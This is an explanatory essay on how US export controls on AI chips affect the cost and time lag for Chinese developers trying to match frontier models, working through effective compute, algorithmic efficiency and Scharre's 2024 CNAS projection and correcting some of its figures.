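# What it costs to keep pace with frontier AI when better chips are denied but algorithms improve

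## What is being projected, and for whom

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and "the frontier" also means the few companies that train such models. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best of those chips to China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai can still hire good researchers, read what others publish and adopt better training methods as these appear, but they cannot freely buy the hardware their American rivals train on.

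A hardware-restricted developer is one denied some or all of the improvement in AI chips after a certain date. Several analysts have tried to quantify this disadvantage, either as the extra money the developer must spend to keep up or as the time by which it falls behind.

The handicap falls on hardware because hardware is the input that a government can withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it, and many developers can use it at once. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies control the key steps in making them, so a state with leverage over those companies can deny chips to a buyer.

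The best-known projection starts from this asymmetry. It comes from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre models chips, money and algorithms, but leaves out data because he thinks a hard limit on it is unlikely. His growth rates are estimates from early 2024 and are now out of date, but the quantities he defines are still the usual ones.

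### Training compute and what a dollar buys

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training consists of running data through the network and nudging the numbers, over and over, so that the outputs improve. Each pass consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the count of all of them, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Four factors fix the count:

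training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Speed here means the peak number of operations per second a chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a real training run achieves. It stays well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Scharre starts his projection from OpenAI's GPT-4. He takes its training compute to be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cites leaked information that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips. Suppose each chip could do about 3 × 10^14 operations per second and utilisation was about one third. The cluster would then do 2.5 × 10^18 useful operations per second and finish the run in 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days. A developer whose chips ran at half that speed could reach the same total in the same time with 50,000 chips, or in a little over six months with 25,000.

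On paper, then, worse chips put no ceiling on training compute. They make it dearer, which is why one can express a hardware restriction in dollars at all. (Scharre himself calls it naive to assume that a developer can make up for old chips simply by paying for more of them.)

The quantity that links chips to money is price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, which analysts usually give in FLOP per second per dollar. If utilisation and training time stay the same, then

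growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

In the data available to Scharre, the training compute of the largest models was doubling every 7.0 months and the price-performance of machine-learning chips every 2.1 years. Developers rarely publish what they spend, so he estimated the growth in cost by subtracting the growth in price-performance from the growth in compute, both measured in doublings. Compute doubled about 1.7 times a year and price-performance about 0.5 times, which leaves about 1.2 doublings a year for spending. Without rounding, this gives his estimate that the cost of training a frontier model doubled every 9.7 months. Counted in doublings, larger budgets therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the growth in compute. The rest came from better chips, which is the part that export controls act on.

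This calculation covers only the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. A developer's total compute bill is larger because experiments, failed runs and serving users also require chips. Scharre uses an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's final run, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of $100 million, which may include earlier experiments.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

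Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given capability. Suppose the best method in 2022 needs 2 × 10^25 operations to bring a model to a certain test score, and a method found a year later needs 1 × 10^25 to reach the same score. Algorithmic efficiency has then doubled without any change in chips.

Such gains can come simply from dividing the same compute better between model size and training data. Scharre cites the language model Chinchilla, which outperformed the earlier Gopher with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, but its developers trained it on four times as much data.

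Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress in one figure:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is set to 1 in a base year. Scharre uses 2022, so effective compute is measured in "2022 FLOP". In the example, a run of 1 × 10^25 operations with the new method is worth 2 × 10^25 in base-year terms. The developer can train a model with the old capability using half the compute, or keep using 2 × 10^25 operations, now worth 4 × 10^25, and get a better model. Frontier developers mostly do the second, which advances the frontier, while those who come after them can do the first and reach the old frontier with less compute.

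Scharre put the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency for large language models at 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That is about 1.4 doublings a year. Growth in training compute adds another 1.7, so effective compute grows nearly ninefold each year. His straightforward projection for 2024 was a frontier model with ten times the training compute of GPT-4 and about 80 times its effective compute.

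In this accounting, matching a frontier model means reaching the same effective compute, which is a proxy for capability. The proxy is based on scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on test data falls smoothly as its size, training data and training compute grow. Scharre also relies on a 2023 analysis by David Owen, of the research group Epoch, who found that average performance across a large benchmark followed scale fairly closely, though performance on single tasks varied a good deal. A restricted developer with the same effective compute as the frontier should therefore have a model of about the same general level, but not necessarily one as good at a particular task, such as writing code.

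In the model, growth comes from spending, chips and algorithms. A hardware restriction removes the growth from chips. Algorithms still contribute only if better methods also reach the restricted developer, which is a large assumption.

### The American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the first of the relevant rules on 7 October 2022. Its stated concern was China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, including the design of nuclear weapons, and for surveillance of its own citizens. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an exporter needs a licence to send China a chip that meets two conditions at once:

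- The chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers on which it operates, comes to 4,800 or more.

A chip reaches the second limit at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is the speed assumed in the arithmetic for GPT-4, so the limit fell within the range of hardware then used to train frontier models. Officials review most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

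The rule also covers chips made outside the United States if their makers depend on certain American technology or software. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of the bureau, explained at a public event three weeks later that a Chinese company could no longer bring home an advanced chip it had designed and expected the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

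Scharre lists the A100 and the H100, both from the American designer Nvidia, among the chips that fell under these limits. The A100 dated from 2020 and had already trained several milestone models, and the H100 was its successor. A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by falling short of one. It made the A800 and the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Of the four factors, slower connections leave chip speed unchanged but lower utilisation, because the thousands of chips that train one model must constantly exchange results. Large training runs on the 800 series were therefore less efficient and more expensive, but still possible, and Chinese firms bought about 100,000 of these chips.

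A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October, which extended the controls to the A800 and H800. According to the National Law Review, the new rule took effect on 16 November, kept the earlier performance threshold and dropped connection speed as a criterion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around connection speed.

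The 2023 rule also added a limit on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Export Compliance Daily reported that a chip now needs a licence if it scores 4,800 on the old measure, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The bureau was concerned that Chinese buyers could otherwise purchase more of the smaller chips and combine them to get the same computing power. The formula for training compute allows this substitution of more chips for faster ones.

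The 2022 rule also covered chip manufacturing, because controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equivalents at home. Estevez described restrictions on the tools for making logic chips, the kind that do the computing, at the 14-nanometre generation and below (smaller numbers denote newer processes). The rule also restricted the parts Chinese firms might use to build such tools themselves, and the help American citizens and residents could give in running advanced production lines. It did not restrict older processes, at 28 nanometres and above. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted similar controls on equipment, and Scharre notes that they and the United States together hold 90 percent of the world market for it.

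### Why a fixed threshold widens the gap

The projections depend less on where the threshold stood in 2022 than on what would happen to it afterwards. Scharre reports that US officials intended to keep it fixed even as faster chips came out. A later administration could revise that plan, and it did not hold in full. By January 2026 the Trump administration had relaxed the controls on chip sales, the subject of Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026), but Washington has also moved to require licences for renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. A fixed threshold is still a simple premise for a projection, and its consequences are easy to work out.

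Suppose two developers start with the same chips, but only one may buy better ones. Price-performance at the frontier doubles every 2.1 years. The unrestricted developer's dollar therefore buys 1.4 times as much computation as the other's after one year, 1.9 times after two years, 3.7 times after four and ten times after seven. The restricted developer's dollar still buys as much as it did at the start, but the other developer keeps getting better chips, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.4 every year for as long as chips improve at that pace.

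If the threshold instead rose along with the best chips, so that Washington always allowed China to buy what had been the best chip two years earlier, the unrestricted developer's advantage would stay at about 1.9 times.

The pace of improvement is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 2.1 years runs from 1.6 to 2.9 years, so after four years the advantage could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.7 times. The gap grows at every value in that range, and it stops growing only if frontier chips stop improving or the restricted developer obtains better ones.

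Price-performance can improve under a fixed threshold, because the rules limit how fast a chip may be but not how cheaply it may be sold. If an old chip falls in price every year, a restricted developer gets more computation per dollar even though the threshold has not moved. Scharre's projection excludes this by assuming that such a developer gains nothing from later advances in hardware, which is one reason he describes his result as an upper bound on the developer's costs.

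Under that assumption, the projection concerns a developer whose available chips stop improving at some date, while training methods keep improving for everyone. How much must that developer spend to match the frontier model at a given later date? If it cannot spend that much, how long after the frontier does it reach the same capability?

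## Keeping pace, catching up and lagging: the basic model

What a restricted developer must spend follows from the definition of effective compute. Let S be what the frontier developer spends on its final training run, P the number of operations a dollar buys, and A algorithmic efficiency. The frontier model then has

effective compute = S × P × A

The restricted developer gets P_R operations for its dollar where the frontier developer gets P_F, and its training methods have efficiency A_R where the frontier's have A_F. It matches the frontier model when its own spending, multiplied by P_R and A_R, comes to the same total. Solving for that spending gives

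cost of keeping pace = S × (P_F / P_R) × (A_F / A_R)

The cost penalty is the product of the two fractions, the number of dollars the restricted developer needs for each dollar its rival spends. P_F/P_R is the handicap in chips and A_F/A_R is the handicap in methods, which can be larger. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company needed four times the computing power for comparable results, with a factor of two in computing power and another factor of two for less efficient use of data. If that entire factor of four came from methods, a developer whose chips stopped improving a year ago would face a penalty of 1.4 × 4, or 5.6.

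### Why shared progress in algorithms cancels out

Suppose instead that every developer learns of a better method on the same day. A_F and A_R rise together, their ratio stays at one, and the cost of keeping pace is S × P_F/P_R however good the method is. If efficiency doubles, the restricted developer can train any given model with half the compute, but the frontier developer uses the same gain to train a stronger model. Matching that model takes the restricted developer as much compute as before.

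The saving is real if the target stands still. Take a model that was at the frontier when the restricted developer's chips stopped improving, and that cost S_0 to train. After t years,

cost of a fixed capability = S_0 × 2^(−ct)

where c is the catch-up rate, the number of times a year that the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability halves. In the basic model c is simply the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which on Scharre's estimate is 1.43 doublings a year. A developer that can also buy better chips sees the cost fall faster.

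The table applies his growth rates to a frontier run that costs $100 million in the year the chips stop improving. The starting cost is arbitrary.

| Years later | Frontier developer's cost | Restricted developer's cost of keeping pace | Restricted developer's cost of the year-0 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $236 million | $328 million | $37 million |
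| 2 | $556 million | $1.08 billion | $14 million |
| 3 | $1.3 billion | $3.5 billion | $5 million |
| 4 | $3.1 billion | $11.6 billion | $2 million |

By year three, the restricted developer can train the old frontier model for a twentieth of its original price, but matching the new frontier model takes 35 times the original price. It uses the same chips and methods in both cases. Without better chips, it can only increase compute by spending more, so its cost of keeping pace doubles every 7.0 months, as fast as training compute, while the frontier developer's cost doubles every 9.7 months.

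### The access effect and the performance effect

Better chips or better algorithms shift the whole curve of performance against investment. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) name two effects of this shift. The access effect is the fall in the money needed to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is the rise in the performance a given sum of money yields.

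Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an example of the access effect. The performance effect does not show up as a lower price, because a developer with a large budget spends as much as before, or more, and gets new capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, estimating algorithmic progress both as falling compute for a fixed capability and as rising capability for a fixed amount of compute.

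To show the effects together, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches some capability X first. The company gets there later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has reached a higher level of performance. All three gain, and their order stays the same. The paper stresses that this depends on everyone receiving the same improvements. A hardware-restricted developer receives only the improvements that come from algorithms, so both effects are weaker for it than for its rival.

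People confuse the two costs partly because the press reports only one of them. When a company announces that it has trained a good model cheaply, readers compare its spending with that of the developers who reached the same level first. Those developers trained their models earlier, so the comparison is about the cost of a fixed capability, and it will show a large saving even if the newcomer did nothing unusual.

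DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, are the standard example. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. The low cost prompted a Brookings Institution commentary titled *DeepSeek Shows the Limits of US Export Controls on AI Chips*. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei instead compared V3's cost with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 a factor of two worse than American models developed about a year earlier. On those figures, V3 would have been on trend if it cost one eighth as much to train as those models.

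Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter controls, so there is some reason to doubt his inputs. His reasoning holds up without them, because a cheap reproduction of last year's model is not evidence that this year's model has become cheap to match.

Amodei also disputes the assumption behind the confusion, that AI is a product of constant quality that starts out expensive and gets cheaper. He reports that companies usually respond to efficiency gains by spending more on training, because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them. If he is right, shared algorithmic progress can hurt the restricted developer, because S goes up while A drops out of the formula.

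Data on released models fit this account. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the paper's data. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

### From a shortfall in compute to a lag in years

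A developer that cannot pay the penalty falls behind. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes a "critical period" between the first appearance of a capability and the point when many others can reproduce it. The basic model gives the length of that period for a single restricted developer.

Let r be the compute ratio, the frontier developer's training compute divided by the restricted developer's at the same date, and let k be the number of times a year that frontier training compute doubles. The derivation takes three steps:

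1. A frontier model that appeared L years ago took less compute than today's, by a factor of 2^(kL).
2. Better methods have since cut the compute needed to reproduce it by a further factor of 2^(cL). Reproducing it now takes today's frontier compute divided by 2^((k + c)L).
3. The restricted developer has today's frontier compute divided by r. The best old model it can reproduce is the one for which 2^((k + c)L) equals r.

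Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the lag:

L = log2(r) / (k + c)

With Scharre's growth rates, k is 1.71 and c is 1.43, so k + c is 3.14. If the frontier developer has ten times the compute, log2(r) is 3.32 and the lag is 3.32 / 3.14, or about 1.06 years. As a check, today's frontier model takes about 3.5 times as much compute as the one from 1.06 years ago, and methods have improved by a factor of about 2.85 since then. Multiplied together, these give the factor of ten.

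If the restricted developer's budget falls by another factor of ten, so that r is 100, the lag doubles to about 2.1 years. (For comparison, CNAS (2024) put hardware-restricted developers two to three years behind.) Each further tenfold cut adds another 1.06 years. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of r, even very unequal budgets produce lags of only a few years.

The catch-up rate is in the denominator of the lag, so shared algorithmic progress shortens the lag but doesn't change the cost of keeping pace. This is because the lag compares today's methods with an old model, while the cost of keeping pace compares them with a model that used them too. Without shared algorithmic progress, a tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 1.9 years. If the restricted developer's methods are also behind, r is multiplied by A_F/A_R. Liang's factor of four would add about 0.64 years to the lag.

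When k is higher, the frontier moves faster and a given compute ratio corresponds to a shorter lag, because the frontier was at the restricted developer's level more recently. If all budgets stayed constant, as in the example of the three investors, compute would grow only through better chips, by 0.48 doublings a year, and a tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 1.7 years. But faster growth at the frontier also tends to increase r, so it is not necessarily good for those behind.

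The lag changes over time as the ratio r changes. If a developer has as much compute as the frontier on the day its chips stop improving, and its budget also stays fixed in dollars, its compute never grows and log2(r) rises by 1.71 a year. The lag then grows by 1.71 / 3.14, or about 0.55 years, every year, and reaches 2.2 years after four years.

If its budget instead grows as fast as the frontier's, the ratio rises only with price-performance, by 0.48 doublings a year, and each year adds about 0.15 years of lag. After four years this developer is about seven months behind, and it could close the gap by spending 3.7 times as much as its rival. A developer with frozen chips and a frozen budget loses 0.55 years annually, and the frozen budget accounts for about 0.39 of those. At these growth rates, failing to raise more money sets a developer back considerably more than failing to get better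 chips.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation with somewhat different growth rates. A developer with a fixed budget that can still buy new chips moves along the frontier's path at about 0.55 times the frontier's speed, so it falls about 0.45 years further behind each year. (The match with the yearly loss of 0.55 above is a coincidence.) At the same growth rates, denying it better chips as well would cut its speed to about 0.42 times the frontier's.

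The formula has to be applied to developers rather than countries. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* discusses why China would be only three to six months behind if America had five times the compute. On Scharre's growth rates, a fivefold ratio gives a lag of about nine months. The paper's explanation starts from the fact that both countries divide their chips among many companies and applications. By the same formula, a lag of three to six months corresponds to a ratio of between 1.7 and 3, and two leading developers could well be that close in compute even if their countries are not.

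Algorithmic efficiency may also depend on the scale of training, in which case a single number that rises over time would not fully describe it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and the rebalancing of model size and data behind Chinchilla. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. The cancellation in the cost of keeping pace still holds, because a developer that keeps pace trains at the frontier's scale. But a developer with a tenth of the compute would get less than the full gain, so it would lag by more than the formula gives.

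Discovering new algorithms also takes compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the bottleneck. If so, k and c are not independent, and a slowdown in compute would eventually slow algorithms too. However, followers learn from others' successes what can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which several companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch still doubts that such spillovers are large enough to close the gap.

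### The case for convergence

Two models can be years apart and hardly differ in use. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this is where AI is heading. Their "meek" models are those of developers with small budgets, and they compare models by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. They take the relation between loss and effective compute C from the research on Chinchilla:

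loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest shrinks slowly as C grows, and halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute. A developer far along this curve gets very little for its next billion dollars, while one that started later can still make the larger gains that come earlier on the curve.

The argument depends on several premises. Both developers begin by investing $1,000, and the meek one keeps investing that amount while the other's investment grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both have access to the same chips, which improve 1.4-fold a year, and the same algorithms, which improve 2.8-fold a year. They train on the same distribution of data with the fixed objective of predicting text, and loss continues to follow the power law.

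With these numbers, the gap in loss widens for about 3.3 years to a peak of 0.20, then narrows to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. Over the first ten years, the compute ratio grows to more than 300,000 and the lag to nearly five years. The convergence argument is compatible with the lag formula because the same meek developer falls further behind in years while getting closer in loss.

A hardware-restricted developer does not receive the better chips, so one of the premises does not hold for it. If only that developer loses the 1.4-fold annual improvement in chips, the gap peaks at 0.28 and is still 0.16 after ten years. It eventually closes because better algorithms alone keep moving the developer towards the floor.

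Gundlach and colleagues could gather only limited evidence from released models. They found that the best model available at a given cost of use had moved much closer to the best model overall on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from data chosen adaptively or generated by AI. This reservation is serious because since 2024 developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and not just by imitating text.

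### Where small differences count

Loss is an average over all text, so it can hide a large difference between models on the few hard passages. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which makes up a tiny share of a model's training text. Learning the rules of arithmetic barely changes the average, but it lets a model do something that others cannot.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, one mistake ruins it, and a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps. The model then has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps for a model that scores 99 percent on single steps and about 690 for one that scores 99.9 percent, even though the two scores are almost identical.

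Fogelson and colleagues use this relation to revise the argument of *Meek Models*, which three of them wrote. They prove that the gap between a fixed budget and a growing one always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of task a model can complete has no obvious limit and grows far faster than that, so on this measure the frontier developer's lead keeps growing. They note that even where the gap closes, it widens first and may take a long time to close.

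They conclude that export controls on compute can sustain a gap in capabilities whose value has no upper limit, but only cause a delay where the value has one. Some dangerous uses have such a limit. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps towards a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm, which then depends mainly on how many developers can reach that point.

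Competition differs again because the reward goes to whoever is ahead. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a small budget is enough to beat any human player, but the phone still loses to a stronger engine. Pilz and colleagues expect the same of trading and litigation, where a slight advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal. Fogelson and colleagues point to government contracts that go to the best model, however small its lead. In cyber operations, a developer that is six months behind may find only flaws that its opponent has already found and fixed.

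As long as more effective compute means a better model, a restricted developer's lag in time is the same whether one measures capability by loss, test scores or the length of tasks. The choice of measure affects how large a capability gap a year of lag represents.

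## The 2024 projection by the Center for a New American Security

In the chapter "Costs for Hardware-Restricted Actors", Scharre considers a developer that gets no better chips after a certain date. He projects that by 2027 it would pay about ten times as much as its rivals to train a frontier model, and that it would reach any given level of capability two to three years after them. A reader can reproduce both results from a few inputs, and doing so reveals two inconsistencies in the printed text.

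### The inputs

| Input | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPT-4's final training run | $50 million | $30–90 million (90%) |
| Training compute of GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1–3.9 × 10^25 (90%) |
| Doubling time of frontier training cost | 9.7 months | 7.3–13.5 months (95%) |
| Doubling time of frontier training compute | 7.0 months | 5.7–8.6 months (95%) |
| Doubling time of price-performance | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.9 years (95%) |
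| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 8.4 months | 5.3–13 months (95%) |

Scharre dates GPT-4 to 2022, when OpenAI finished training it, and gives all costs in 2022 dollars. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as the median trend for large models at the time, so a projection that starts from it describes each year's largest training run rather than that of a typical large model.

If GPT-4 cost twice as much as estimated, every later cost would double, but nothing else would change. Errors in the growth rates matter more because they compound. Scharre's central projection for a frontier run in 2030 is $50 billion, but the low and high ends of the interval for cost growth give $7 billion and $450 billion.

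### How the penalty reaches ten

The projection takes the frontier developer's cost in a given year and multiplies it by the cost penalty. Since everyone has the same algorithms in this chapter, the penalty depends only on how much chips have improved since the restricted developer lost access to new ones. Scharre puts that date at 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100. He does not print a formula, but his numbers follow from this one:

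cost penalty = 2^((year − 2020) / 2.1)

The table recomputes the projection from his rates. The last column shows the penalty if the chips had stopped improving in 2022 instead.

| Year | Frontier developer's cost | Penalty, chips frozen in 2020 | Restricted developer's cost | Penalty, chips frozen in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | 1.9 | $97 million | 1.0 |
| 2024 | $280 million | 3.7 | $1.0 billion | 1.9 |
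| 2025 | $650 million | 5.2 | $3.4 billion | 2.7 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 7.2 | $11 billion | 3.7 |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 10.1 | $37 billion | 5.2 |
| 2028 | $8.6 billion | 14.0 | $120 billion | 7.2 |

These match Scharre's published figures. He gives a penalty of twofold in 2022, nearly fourfold in 2024, fivefold in 2025 and tenfold by 2027, and costs of about $1 billion in 2024, more than $3 billion in 2025 and $120 billion in 2028.

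Scharre assumes that a large corporation could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff were big enough, and that anything more would have to come from governments. At his growth rates, the cost of a training run passes $20 billion in 2029 for the frontier developer and in mid-2026 for the restricted developer. By 2028, a single run would cost the restricted developer nearly five times the Apollo programme's peak annual cost, which he gives as $25 billion in today's money. This is what he means when he writes that hardware restrictions price a developer out of the frontier.

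The dollar figures assume that frontier spending keeps doubling every 9.7 months. Elsewhere in the report, Scharre considers this unsustainable and tries a version in which the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year. The 2027 frontier run then costs $1.2 billion, so the restricted developer would need about $12 billion instead of $37 billion. The penalty is still tenfold because it depends only on chips, and it would stop growing if chips stopped improving. In a scenario equivalent to an abrupt halt in chip progress around 2031, the formula gives a final penalty of about 38-fold.

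Scharre draws an uncertainty band around the restricted developer's cost, and it reflects only the uncertainty about how fast chips improve. For 2027 that interval gives a penalty of anywhere between 5 and 21. But the band is probably too wide in one respect. Scharre derived the growth of spending from that of compute, so if chips improved faster than he thought, frontier developers must have increased their spending more slowly, and for the restricted developer the two errors nearly cancel. Holding compute growth at its measured rate, its cost in 2028 comes to between $100 billion and $150 billion across the whole interval for chips. Holding frontier spending fixed instead, as the band seems to do, gives $58 billion to $275 billion. (The uncertainty in compute growth itself, which the band leaves out, is much larger than either.)

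### The date of the freeze

The chapter gives two dates for the freeze. In the text, the restricted developer gets no hardware improvements after 2020, but the captions of both figures put the cutoff after 2022. Only 2020 fits the results. With a freeze in 2022, the penalty would be about fivefold in 2027 and would not reach tenfold until 2029. The second figure also shows the restricted developer paying $100 million for a GPT-4-level model in 2022, twice the frontier developer's cost, which makes sense only if it had already missed two years of hardware improvements.

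Whether the freeze begins in 2020 or 2022 changes every cost in the projection by a factor of 1.9. There is a case for 2022, because the controls began only that October and Chinese firms could still legally buy the H800, a version of the A100's successor, until late 2023. Scharre says that the twofold penalty for 2022 is not an accurate estimate of what a GPT-4-level model would have cost on permitted chips that year. He wanted to show how quickly the cost of keeping pace becomes unaffordable. That happens with either date, because a freeze in 2022 delays any given cost by only about seven months.

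### The falling cost of an old frontier model

The second half of the chapter covers the cost of a fixed capability. In Scharre's three examples, the cost of a GPT-4-level model falls to $7 million by 2024, that of a 2026 frontier model to about $50 million by 2030, and that of a 2028 frontier model to $600 million by 2032. He attributes these declines entirely to algorithmic progress.

These figures don't match his own rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 7.2 in two years and 52 in four. The next table applies these reductions to the restricted developer's initial cost, then adds the improvement in chips that the developer is supposed to be denied.

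| Frontier model of | Restricted developer's initial cost | Years of waiting | Printed cost | Recomputed, algorithms alone | Recomputed, algorithms and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $97 million | 2 | $7 million | $13 million | $7 million |
| 2026 | $11 billion | 4 | $50 million | $210 million | $57 million |
| 2028 | $120 billion | 4 | $600 million | $2.3 billion | $610 million |

The figures for 2030 and 2032 fit only if the developer also benefits from better chips. The $7 million for 2024 can be explained by better algorithms alone, which would reduce the frontier developer's $50 million cost to that amount. A developer that started from $97 million, however, would still have to pay $13 million.

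This is probably because Scharre reused a rate from the preceding chapter, on proliferation, where developers have access to both kinds of progress. He calculates there that a model costing $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031, which is correct for the combined rate.

The corrected cost to the restricted developer after four years is about four times the chapter's figure. The developer could instead wait longer and pay the chapter's price. Algorithmic improvement alone takes about 5.4 years to cut the cost of the 2026 model to $50 million, or the cost of the 2028 model to $600 million.

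### Where two to three years comes from

The correction doesn't necessarily lengthen the headline delay. Scharre writes in his summary that restricted developers will match once-frontier models "only two to three years behind the frontier", provided algorithmic improvements remain widely available. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is unlikely to rest on the examples above, in which a developer waits until the model costs a small fraction of its original price.

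A natural reading is that the delay ends when the restricted developer can train a model for the sum the frontier developer originally paid. Algorithms must then make up for the whole penalty. The penalty takes 2.1 years to double and algorithmic efficiency takes 0.7 years, exactly a third as long, so

delay = (year of the frontier model − 2020) / 3

This gives a delay of 2.0 years for a frontier model of 2026, 2.3 years for one of 2027 and 3.0 years for one of 2029. If Scharre meant this, his finding holds with algorithmic improvement alone, and the mistake in the dollar figures does not affect it. With a freeze in 2022, each delay would be eight months shorter.

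Under the formula, the delay of two to three years grows the longer chips stay frozen. Each further year adds four months, so the delay for a frontier model of 2032 would be four years. The delay is also sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. For the 2027 model, it ranges from 1.5 to 3.6 years across the interval around the 8.4 months.

The projection also assumes that the restricted developer has a smaller budget than its rival. By the time the restricted developer pays $3.6 billion for the equivalent of the 2027 model, the frontier developer's budget has grown about sevenfold. Under the lag formula given earlier, a restricted developer that could match its rival's current spending would be only about one year behind in 2027. More than half of the delay therefore comes from the smaller budget.

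### An upper bound on what?

Scharre calls his estimate "an upper bound on cost for hardware-restricted actors" because it assumes that the controls work perfectly, which he doubts. Suppliers were reportedly smuggling chips into China, though nobody knew how many. Chinese researchers could rent computing power from cloud providers, which the rules of early 2024 did not cover, and companies might get round the rules by changing their corporate structure. China was also making progress with its own chips. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in 2023, used a chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made with a 7-nanometre process. Scharre expected SMIC to struggle to mass-produce such chips, but he did not expect the controls to remain effective forever. Any of these sources would give the restricted developer more computation for its money than the formula allows.

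Scharre says that his projection probably underestimates the engineering difficulties of using more old chips for longer. It puts a frontier training run in 2027 at 8 × 10^27 FLOP, 380 times as large as GPT-4's. GPT-4 reportedly took 25,000 chips, so the 2027 run would take about 9.5 million chips of the same speed, at the same utilisation and over the same time. The formula prices those chips as though the last million were as easy to use as the first. Scharre writes in an appendix that raising the money for 100,000 chips may be simpler than networking them into a usable cluster. Longer runs also slow down research, because developers have to wait for the result of one run before planning the next, and the projection does not include the cost of this delay.

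The estimate is an upper bound only in that it assumes the worst about which chips the developer can get. It assumes close to the best about how well the developer can use them and how soon it learns of better algorithms, so the true cost could be higher or lower than the estimate. Keeping pace in 2027 could therefore cost more than ten times as much, although the term "upper bound" suggests otherwise.

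### The record on frontier cost and compute

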